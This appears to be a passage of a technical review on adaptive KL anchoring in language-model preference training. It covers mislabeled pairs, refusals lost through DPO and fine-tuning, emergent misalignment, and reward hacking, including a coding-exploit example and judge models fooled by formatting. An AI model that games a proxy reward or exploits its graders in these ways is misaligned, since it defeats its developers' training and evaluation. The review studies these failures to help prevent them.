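Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs are mostly not labeling errors. When they flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k, performance dropped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because flipping every label also makes the correct ones wrong. If 30% of the labels were wrong before, 70% would be wrong afterward. The result suggests that most of the hard labels are right, but a large minority could still be wrong.

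The second row of the table is a fairer test because it flips only the labels that conflict with a reward model's scores. The gain was at most 0.9 points. *RLTHF* did the same on Anthropic-HH and TL;DR and found a clearer benefit: DPO improved more with the flipped labels than with the originals on both datasets. The two results are compatible, since UltraFeedback appears to have far fewer wrong labels.

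The best evidence for a limit on capacity comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on growing shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs, and fitted a curve to find the best share for each size. It was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. About a sixth of the pairs therefore harmed the smallest model but helped the largest. If those pairs were mislabeled, the largest model should not have benefited from them, although it may also tolerate noise better.

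The printed examples are consistent with pairs being hard for more than one reason. The easiest pairs contrast a clear answer with a rambling one written in baby talk. Around the 60% mark, the labels are correct but the tasks require long arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs appear mislabeled. In one, the user asks the model to punctuate a short phrase. The preferred response adds a long travel description, while the rejected one just punctuates the phrase.

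### Are the difficult pairs the disagreement pairs?

Difficult pairs and disagreement pairs are related, but nobody has measured how much they overlap. Gao, Li and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by its loss after training on other pairs. That loss depends on m, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever the reference margin. A disagreement pair is therefore easy by their measure if training on other pairs quickly raises its margin, and a pair on which the reference model agrees with the label is hard if that training lowers its margin.

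Length probably creates some overlap. In the three hardest examples, the preferred response is generally much longer than the rejected one, so the reference margin is likely to be negative. In the easiest examples, the rejected response is longer. The link is weaker across the whole dataset. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses, but lengths in the easy, medium and hard groups overlapped too much to predict difficulty. The score differences assigned by a reward model and by GPT-4 could not predict it either.

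The performance results also suggest limited overlap between the disagreement pairs and the hardest pairs. HyPO gives more weight to disagreement pairs, while Gao, Li and colleagues discard the hardest 50%. With Llama-3-8B and β = 0.01, both methods beat DPO. If the two groups were mostly the same pairs, it would be surprising if both methods helped. But HyPO changed the weights only modestly in that run, and the judge's preferences could account for some of either gain.

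### Which disagreements justify a weaker anchor

A weaker anchor helps only when the label is correct and the model can learn the preference. If the label is wrong, it is better to correct it or drop the pair. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models (2024)* simulated different kinds of noise in summarization and dialogue tasks and found that filtering was the most effective remedy.

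A weaker anchor may still do harm when the label is correct but the pair is beyond the model's capacity. A policy that can't learn long arithmetic could lower its loss by copying the length or tone of the correct answers. Gao, Li and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would account for the damage that correctly labeled hard pairs seem to do.

A pair may also have no correct order to learn, because its two responses are equally good. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. As the share of tied pairs rose, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so learning a strong preference from such pairs hurts performance. HyPO would also move the policy on some tied pairs, as in the earlier example with evenly split labels.

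Discarding every difficult pair can also hurt performance. After training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 40.7% before preference training. Gemma-2-9B showed no such drop. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's drop to correct answers in the wrong format, and part to the loss of mathematical examples, which are often among the harder pairs. Keeping the easiest 60% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%, so the added 10% may have contained pairs it could still learn from. Those pairs are the best candidates for a weaker anchor.

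Neither the reference margin nor the held-out loss can reliably identify difficult or mislabeled pairs. A wrong label and a rare but learnable skill can both produce a high loss, because training on the other pairs does not prepare the policy for either. An independent reward model or a second human label can help detect a wrong label. Training a larger model can show whether a pair is too hard for a smaller one, though difficulty has to be measured again for each policy. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when Gao, Li and colleagues trained it using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the examples instead of its own ranking.

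Even on correctly labeled pairs, a policy that learns to rank the responses correctly may not write better ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with the reference margin multiplied by values from 0 to 2. When the multiplier was at least 1.25, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. When a weaker reference term let the policy move further from its starting point, its ranking accuracy rose but its win rate fell.

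## Safety behavior lost in fine-tuning, and where the change was concentrated

A policy can learn to rank two responses correctly and still become less safe, because it may generate a different response from either one. Several studies have traced lost refusals and skills to particular preference pairs or tokens. None loosened the KL anchor on selected examples and measured the harm on those examples, but together they suggest where an anchor matters most.

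### Refusals lost while training a model to refuse

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred response less likely even though its margin over the rejected one grows. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers the preferred response to −30 and the rejected one to −50. The margin grows by 20 nats, so the loss is the same as if the preferred response had gained 20 nats and the rejected one had not changed. But the preferred response is now 22,000 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

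Those other responses can have the opposite meaning. When Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They attribute this to the update following the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two words. Subtracting the vectors largely cancels what the words have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with refusing.

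The same thing happened when they tried to make chat models safer. They took about 370 unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each from the model itself, and labeled refusals as better than answers that complied. On more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After one pass of DPO at β = 0.1, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

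To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it predicts each next token. Let h⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and h⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖².

The score is zero if the two sums are identical and strongly negative if they have nothing in common. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

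On the safety data, the length-corrected score was highest for pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates above their starting level, and raised them more than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

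Five percent of this dataset is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. Less training could therefore explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they increased. The preferred responses still became less likely after filtering, by 28 nats on Llama compared with 48 without filtering. Much of the lost probability presumably now went to other refusals.

These results show that harm can come from an identifiable group of pairs, but HyPO loosens the anchor on a different group. The anchor was equally strong on every pair and still failed because it applies only to the margin. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest uncorrected scores often had a longer rejected response, which makes a positive reference margin likely, so HyPO would usually leave their anchor in place. When both responses are refusals of similar length, the reference margin could have either sign, and HyPO would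 push harder on the pairs where it was negative. MADPO carries a clearer risk because it strengthens preferences where a reward model gives the two responses similar scores, as it often would for two refusals.

### Anchoring the first few tokens

Safety behavior can also depend on a small part of each response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the pre-trained models they were built from and found that, on harmful text, the two differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot".

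Fine-tuning on harmless data can disturb these opening tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After ten training steps on dialogue summaries the rate was 22.1%, and several hundred more steps raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest this happens because the chat model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training summaries start immediately. The mismatch produces very large gradients on the first tokens, which may also disrupt the model's tendency to open with a refusal.

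If this explanation is right, the loss of safety behavior starts at tokens where the reference model gives high probability to a different token from the one in the harmless, correct training data. A rule that loosened the KL anchor at those tokens would loosen it where this model's refusals are most fragile.

Their remedy anchors those tokens more strongly. It minimizes the following sum over the tokens of each training response:

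−Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log(π/π_ref) ).

Qi and colleagues multiply each token's ordinary fine-tuning gradient by 2σ(−β_t · log(π/π_ref)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model assign to the training token at position t. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, its weight is about 0.005 at β_t = 2 but 0.85 at β_t = 0.1.

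The table compares this anchor with no anchor and with an anchor that uses the same β_t at every position. All results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Summary quality measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 25.5 on both summary quality and GSM8K.

| | No anchor | 0.1 throughout | 0.5 throughout | 2 throughout | Stronger on first five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
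| Harmful answers after training on harmful examples (%) | 88.9 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Harmful answers after training on summaries (%) | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Summary quality | 51.7 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy after training on it (%) | 41.7 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 | 37.4 |

A uniformly strong anchor kept the model safe but prevented it from learning mathematics. Anchoring mainly the opening tokens gave nearly the same safety and preserved most of the learning. This method did modestly better than the best uniform setting, 0.5, on the harmful examples in the table, but it more than halved the rate of harmful answers after training on two other harmful datasets, from 17.1% to 8.1% and from 24.3% to 10.9%.

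The improvement after training on summaries came from learning-rate warmup, a gradual increase over the first ten steps that all the anchored runs in the table also used. Warmup alone reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the anchor alone left them at 23.1%. The anchor has no effect on the first update, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, and most of the damage occurs in the first ten steps. With harmful training data, warmup alone had no effect (89.4%), the anchor alone reduced harmful answers to 29.1%, and the two together reduced them to 4.6%.

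This experiment supports uneven anchoring in principle. When Qi and colleagues used a weak anchor on every token, it did not protect the model, but the same anchor on later tokens did little harm once the opening tokens had a stronger one. However, they chose the opening tokens by measuring where the safety behavior was, rather than by how much the training data differed from the model's predictions.

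The right place for the anchor may also vary between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models with DPO in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe text at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard DPO. An anchor on the first five tokens would miss much of the suppression such a model had learned.

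Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select tokens by identity rather than position. They compare a chat model with its pre-trained version on harmful prompts and find the tokens whose probability rose most, such as "cannot" and "but". Their method, PACT, applies a KL penalty only to these tokens, at every position in the response. They report that a penalty on the whole vocabulary either failed to preserve safety or hindered learning of the new task. With up to 10% harmful training data, PACT kept the rate of harmful responses between 5.75% and 9.27% on one benchmark and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

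Wang and colleagues also point out a weakness in the reference model, which during training predicts each token given the training response up to that point. If that text is already harmful, the reference model may also give refusal words a low probability, so staying close to it provides less protection. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction that the reference model makes without the prompt.

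### Tokens where the model confidently disagrees

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether disagreement causes damage. It identifies "confident conflicts", tokens that the model gives a low probability while giving a different token nearly all of the probability. When the researchers excluded tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy from the training loss, the model's general skills barely declined.

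Wrong labels probably don't explain the loss of other skills, because Diao and colleagues' mathematics experiments trained on 19,000 solutions by a stronger model, keeping only correct ones. A large enough change may therefore damage other skills even when it moves the model toward a correct answer.

Excluding tokens also discards useful training data, so the full method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that point, scaled between 0 and 1. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, the weight is about 0.003. If it splits the probability evenly among five tokens, the weight is 0.54. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests and three general ones, including results for ordinary fine-tuning with a uniform KL penalty.

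| | Qwen3-4B, math | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen2.5-32B, math | Qwen2.5-32B, general | GLM4-9B, math | GLM4-9B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| With a uniform KL penalty | 69.0 | 79.6 | 53.6 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.5 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

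EAFT kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and lost less general skill on every model. The uniform penalty removed more than half of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain and did not protect its general skills. On the smallest model, the penalty raised the score on one test of Chinese pronouns from 74.5 to 89.4 but lowered the other two general scores. Its apparent benefit there came only from the pronoun test.

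Large, damaging updates seem to depend on the model's certainty as well as the low probability of the training token. Diao and colleagues compared EAFT with DFT, which weights tokens by probability without considering entropy, and found that DFT lost two to four times as much general skill.

This is the best evidence here against loosening the anchor where the model disagrees with the training data. EAFT learns almost nothing from a training token when the model is confident in a different one. This is nearly the opposite of HyPO's rule, although HyPO compares whole responses rather than single tokens. However, EAFT changes the training signal rather than the anchor, and the experiment measured lost skills rather than reward hacking. EAFT would also limit useful corrections as much as harmful ones, as would the certainty-weighted penalty of Vassoyan and colleagues.

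### Why a change on one prompt affects others

Because all prompts share the model's weights, a training step of size η that makes response A more likely also changes the log-probability of another response B, by approximately

η · ∇log π(A) · ∇log π(B),

where each gradient lists how a small change in every weight would affect that response. If the two gradients point in similar directions, B becomes more likely as well, and if they point in opposite directions, it becomes less likely. A weaker anchor on A allows more or larger steps of this kind, and B's own anchor can resist only if B is in the training data. DualLoop-DPO's loss of safety after training on helpfulness data may be one result, and the drift that Liao and colleagues report on mastered prompts may be another.

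In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how far a model's outputs shift on a new task predicts how much it forgets elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

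They studied the link more closely with a small image classifier. The network first learned to label digits as odd or even and to recognize clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many policies were equally accurate. KL on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL in the opposite direction, which most RLHF penalties use, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved explained at most 58%.

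Two runs with the same accuracy could therefore forget very different amounts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions caused less forgetting than training on arbitrary correct labels or using reinforcement learning. Instead of loosening the anchor for a disagreement pair, a developer may be able to find an equally good response that is more likely under the reference model.

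Reinforcement learning forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning even without a KL penalty. This appears to be because the policy learns from its own samples, to which it already assigns fairly high probability. On science questions, a version that learned only from correct samples changed the model about as little as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. SimPO, which learned from pairs that other models wrote, changed the model and caused forgetting about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Loosening the penalty should therefore cause less forgetting in a reinforcement learning method like APO than in preference training on a fixed dataset.

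The link between KL and forgetting does not show whether uneven loosening is worse than even loosening, because Shenfeld and colleagues averaged KL over all prompts in the new task. If only the average matters, a run with 10 nats of divergence on a tenth of its prompts and none on the rest should cause as much forgetting as a run with 1 nat on every prompt. Diao and colleagues' results suggest that which tokens change also matters, but neither group compared runs with the same average KL distributed differently. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why larger shifts disrupt old skills, or whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

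### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow field starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They then asked it general questions and had a language model judge the answers.

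A KL penalty with a strength of 0.1 reduced harmful answers to the general questions by 91% to 92% in all four fields. After medical training, for example, 1.6% of answers were harmful with the penalty, compared with 19.8% without it. The penalty applied only to the training examples, but it also protected behavior on other questions. Weakening it on some examples could therefore remove protection from prompts that a developer did not think to test.

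For each penalty strength, the table shows the percentage of the medically trained model's answers that the judge considered harmful.

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 19.8 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical questions | 51.7 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 35.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.03 let the model learn the narrow behavior fully, but harm on general questions rose more than sixfold. These figures come from single runs, and the penalty was the same for every example. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with reductions of 86% to 100% at a penalty of 0.1.

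The protection may also be easy to lose. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment still spreads after minimal training without the penalty. In that case the penalty was absent for a period of training rather than loosened on some examples, but the finding suggests that loosening it for even a small part of a run could weaken the protection.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning, so that "+" might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems. With the penalty at 0.1, it solved at most 1%, no better than before training, although it still learned problems with the usual meanings. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7%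 with β = 0.1, but dropped to 61.3% with β = 1.

The penalty did not make it harder for the model to learn to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored zero before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. The penalty probably hindered the "+" task but not this one because the model's predictions were confident about the meaning of "+" and uncertain in Faroese. If so, the penalty mainly hinders tasks that contradict the model's confident predictions, and disagreement-based loosening could help most on those tasks.

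But a safe model should also assign a lower probability to harmful medical advice than to good advice. A rule based on disagreement would therefore tend to loosen the anchor for the harmful advice as well as for the redefined arithmetic.

Kaczér and colleagues got closer to having both by mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, choosing those that misaligned models found much less likely than the original model did. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful answers to general questions by about 94% on average, and the model still learned the redefined arithmetic. However, it gave more incoherent answers than it did with the KL penalty. The same 5% was less effective on the larger model, cutting harmful answers by only 78% after medical training.

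## Methods that tighten or replace the anchor where evidence is thin

An adaptive anchor can depend on how much evidence there is instead of how large a change training calls for. Reinforcement learning researchers developed a simple rule of this kind before preference training became common, and several language-model methods now use similar ideas.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

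Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, consider a developer who has a working policy, the baseline, and a fixed log of its past decisions. The developer wants a better policy but can't test candidates in the real environment. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often the log contains each action a in each state x. If that count is below a threshold N∧, then

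π(a|x) = π_b(a|x),

so the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The rest of the probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose the log contains 100 visits to one state, and the threshold is 10.

| Action | Baseline probability | Times seen | Average reward | Ordinary optimization | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
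| A | 60% | 60 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30 | 0.6 | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| C | 7% | 7 | 0.2 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| D | 3% | 3 | 0.9 | 100% | 3% | 3% |

Ordinary optimization always chooses D, based on only three observations. SPIBB keeps the probabilities of C and D unchanged and moves the remaining probability to B. The looser version can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it drops C.

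SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is no lower than the baseline's return minus ζ, where

ζ = (4·V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated gain over the baseline).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor. A higher threshold shrinks the error term but leaves fewer actions to optimize.

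The bound is very loose. In one of the paper's tests, a grid with 25 squares and four moves, no policy can earn more than 1, but the error term is about 128 with a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action the policy is free to change. The support for small thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests 100,000 times with new datasets and examined the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the log held only one or two examples of some actions. SPIBB's worst runs almost always matched or beat the baseline. The looser version usually did better than SPIBB, although it has no guarantee, as *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out. It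 lost this advantage when the log came from a random policy. Actions that a competent baseline rarely takes are often bad, so its low probability for an action is evidence against that action.

Later work relaxed the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer rule improved safety and average performance at a threshold of 10. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the developer must estimate the baseline from the log. Language-model developers rarely need to do this because they can compute the reference model's probability for any response.

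SPIBB would treat the earlier coding example very differently from a disagreement rule. If the reference model wrote 1,000 responses to the prompt, about one would contain the exploit. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB would keep the exploit's probability at 0.1%, whereas halving β raised it to 96%. When the reference model supplies the data, responses that are unlikely under it also have little evidence, so SPIBB prevents the policy from changing on many of the pairs where HyPO loosens the penalty. If other models wrote the responses, a response that is unlikely under the reference model may still have plenty of data, and SPIBB would then allow a large change on a disagreement pair.

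However, counting protects only against errors that more data would correct. With 20,000 responses, the log would contain about 20 exploits, each with the same inflated proxy score, so SPIBB would treat the exploit as well observed and choose it every time.

### Staying within the reward model's data

Long responses hardly ever repeat, so a language model needs a substitute for counts. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use the probability of each token in the reward model's training data. Their reward model learns this distribution, b, alongside its scores. During reinforcement learning, the value of choosing token a after text s is

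- the usual estimate, if b(a|s) > 0;
- the lowest possible value, if b(a|s) = 0.

A network never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a small cutoff. A single unsupported token gives the whole continuation the lowest value. Once the policy avoids such tokens, all other tokens have the same values as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages changes for which the reward model has good evidence.

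Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts accuracy by comparing smaller proxy reward models with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They paired responses generated during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones.

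They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. Under their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), the gold reward kept rising and ended higher than under any of the five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two ways of combining several reward models. BSPO also avoided over-optimization at KL divergences larger than those where KL-penalized runs failed. A policy can therefore move far from the reference model safely if it stays where the reward model is accurate. Among the methods in this group, this result is the best argument for loosening a KL penalty selectively.

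On a disagreement pair, BSPO would usually permit the full change. The preferred response is in the reward model's data, so its tokens have support even if the reference model considers them unlikely. This helps if the label is right, but BSPO does not protect against a wrong label. An exploit made of ordinary code could also pass the token test. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and say that their method does not address errors from the reward-learning stage. They add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

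### Weaker learning from doubtful labels

Houliston and colleagues' uncertainty-penalized DPO does address doubtful labels. They trained five reward models on different parts of the data and measured how much the scores for each response varied. Call this uncertainty u. The simpler version of their method subtracts u from the reward, which changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( β · (Δθ − Δref) + u_preferred − u_rejected ).

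Uncertainty about the preferred response reduces how far the policy moves toward it. At β = 0.1, if the preferred response's uncertainty exceeds the rejected response's by 1, the optimum moves 10 nats back toward the reference model. But if the two responses are equally uncertain, the uncertainty terms cancel and the pair gets no extra protection.

The main version avoids this by multiplying each response's reward by e^(−u/τ), where u is the response's uncertainty and τ is a temperature. This multiplies each response's log-ratio to the reference model by e^(u/τ) in the loss. When both responses have the same uncertainty, this is equivalent to replacing β with β · e^(u/τ). If e^(u/τ) is 2 and 90% of labels agree, the policy's optimal movement drops from 22 nats to 11.

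A higher β on uncertain pairs strengthens the update at first and weakens it only later in training, although Houliston and colleagues describe the result as a weaker update. A factor of 2 doubles the gradient at the start. At their β of 0.6, the larger factor would begin to weaken the update only after the policy had moved by one to two nats.

They tested the method on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model and scored its responses with the reward models. Mean reward on 500 prompts was −0.001 for ordinary DPO, 0.021 for the best subtraction setting and 0.099 for the best multiplication setting, with standard errors of about 0.011. On the 50 prompts whose training-style pairs had the highest uncertainty, DPO scored −0.271, slightly below the model before preference training (−0.253), while multiplication scored −0.069 at its best setting.

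This is one of the few results measured on the prompts where a method changes the anchor, and it favors a tighter anchor where labels are doubtful. However, the reward models that provided the uncertainty estimates also evaluated the responses, and they ranked only 67% of held-out pairs correctly. Since the model had barely moved from its starting point, the stronger initial push may also explain some of the gain.

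For a disagreement pair, the method keeps the reference margin and tightens the anchor if the reward models disagree with one another. If all five reward models share a bias toward long answers, they will agree about a mislabeled pair, and the method will treat it much like any other pair.

### Testing how fragile a preference is

Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), the method in *Learning Where It Matters*, needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. It measures each pair's margin M as the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses. For every batch, it makes a temporary copy of the policy and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin. The amount by which a pair's margin falls is its Anchor Gap:

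Γ = M(current policy) − M(shifted copy).

The pair's weight in the update is β · σ(c − β · Γ), where Γ is the gap and β and c are fixed settings. With β = 2 and c = 0.5, a pair with no gap gets a weight of 1.24, and a pair with a gap of 1 gets 0.36. GAPO makes a new shifted copy at each step, so despite the name, the copy does not anchor the policy to its starting point.

With 20% of the labels flipped, GAPO gave flipped pairs 16.9% less weight on average by the end of one pass through the data. Flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. A low weight is a helpful but weak signal of a flipped label, because about 70% of the pairs in the lowest fifth had correct labels.

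On ordinary UltraFeedback data, GAPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate with Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 34.5% over three random seeds, compared with 31.4% for SimPO. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO scored 27.8% and SimPO 25.1%, each in a single run. GAPO handled consistent bias less well than random flips. On Anthropic-HH, flipping 40% of labels at random reduced its accuracy at ranking test pairs from 66.8% to 59.8%, while flipping 40% according to response length reduced it to 52.0%, the same as DPO's.

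The paper also measured how much drift different groups of pairs cause. It ranked pairs by Anchor Gap before preference training, then used SimPO to train separate models on the pairs with the smallest gaps, on those with the largest gaps, and on a random selection.

| | Smallest gaps | Random | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL drift, 30% of the data | 0.056 | 0.180 | 0.197 |
| KL drift, 70% of the data | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.338 |
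| Ranking accuracy, 30% of the data | 62.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Ranking accuracy, 70% of the data | 74.7% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Some pairs therefore cause much more drift than others with no gain in accuracy. The starting model also assigned higher probability to the preferred responses in the small-gap pairs. A rule that loosens the anchor where the preferred response is unlikely would probably loosen it on more of the pairs that cause drift. But the largest-gap group was only slightly worse than a random selection, so the result mainly shows that small-gap pairs are safer.

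GAPO would discount a disagreement pair only if its margin were fragile, whatever the reference model preferred. If learning a pair conflicts with learning the rest of the batch, the shift that lowers the average margin raises that pair's margin. This makes the gap negative and gives the pair extra weight, even though the conflict could be a sign of a bad label. Such cases should be uncommon, since 99.4% of the pairs in one check pointed in broadly the same direction as their batch. GAPO also takes about twice as long per step as SimPO.

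### Gradient regularization and reference resets

The methods above choose where to learn less. Gradient regularization instead changes which solutions training favors, and it needs no anchor to the starting model. Training maximizes

J − λ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and ‖∇J‖ measures how sharply J would change after a small change in the model's weights. The penalty favors flat regions, where nearby policies earn similar rewards.

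*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the proxy reward is also more accurate in flat regions. Suppose a judge model rejects a wrong answer but accepts it once the policy adds a few brackets. The proxy reward jumps although the answer's quality has hardly changed, so the proxy must be wrong about at least one version. A policy in a flat region produces fewer such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits text exactly.

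To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. In one set-up, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the responses.

In the earlier experiment where a language model judged GSM8K answers, the gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization reached a true accuracy of 67.8%, about 12 points above the KL penalty. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, gradient regularization reached 75.7%, about 3 points above training with or without the KL penalty. On MATH, accuracy improved in all five difficulty groups between steps 250 and 1,000 with gradient regularization,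 but fell in four of them without regularization. The advantage over a KL penalty was larger when the reward model was less accurate.

The same idea may explain why periodically resetting the reference model works better than lowering β, although both should lead to the same optimum. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm jumped. If training continued after the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the proxy reward model's error on the policy's current responses. The next round then started where the proxy was more reliable. The table shows the percentage of the policy's Reddit summaries that a gold reward model preferred to reference summaries.

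| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped three of the four models in reinforcement learning, but in DPO they changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. The paper suggests that DPO gains little because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

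These results weaken the case for the KL anchor as a protection against reward hacking, since methods that loosen or remove it did better in most of these tests. But a policy is not necessarily honest where the reward is flat. In the coding example, let p be the probability of the exploit. The mean proxy reward is 1 + 0.5p, and its slope with respect to the exploit's log-odds is 0.5 · p · (1 − p). The slope is zero both when the policy is always honest and when it always cheats, so the gradient penalty can make it harder to move between the two but does not favor honesty. The paper also warns that gradient regularization could lead a policy to a flat but incorrect maximum, although this did not appear in its experiments.

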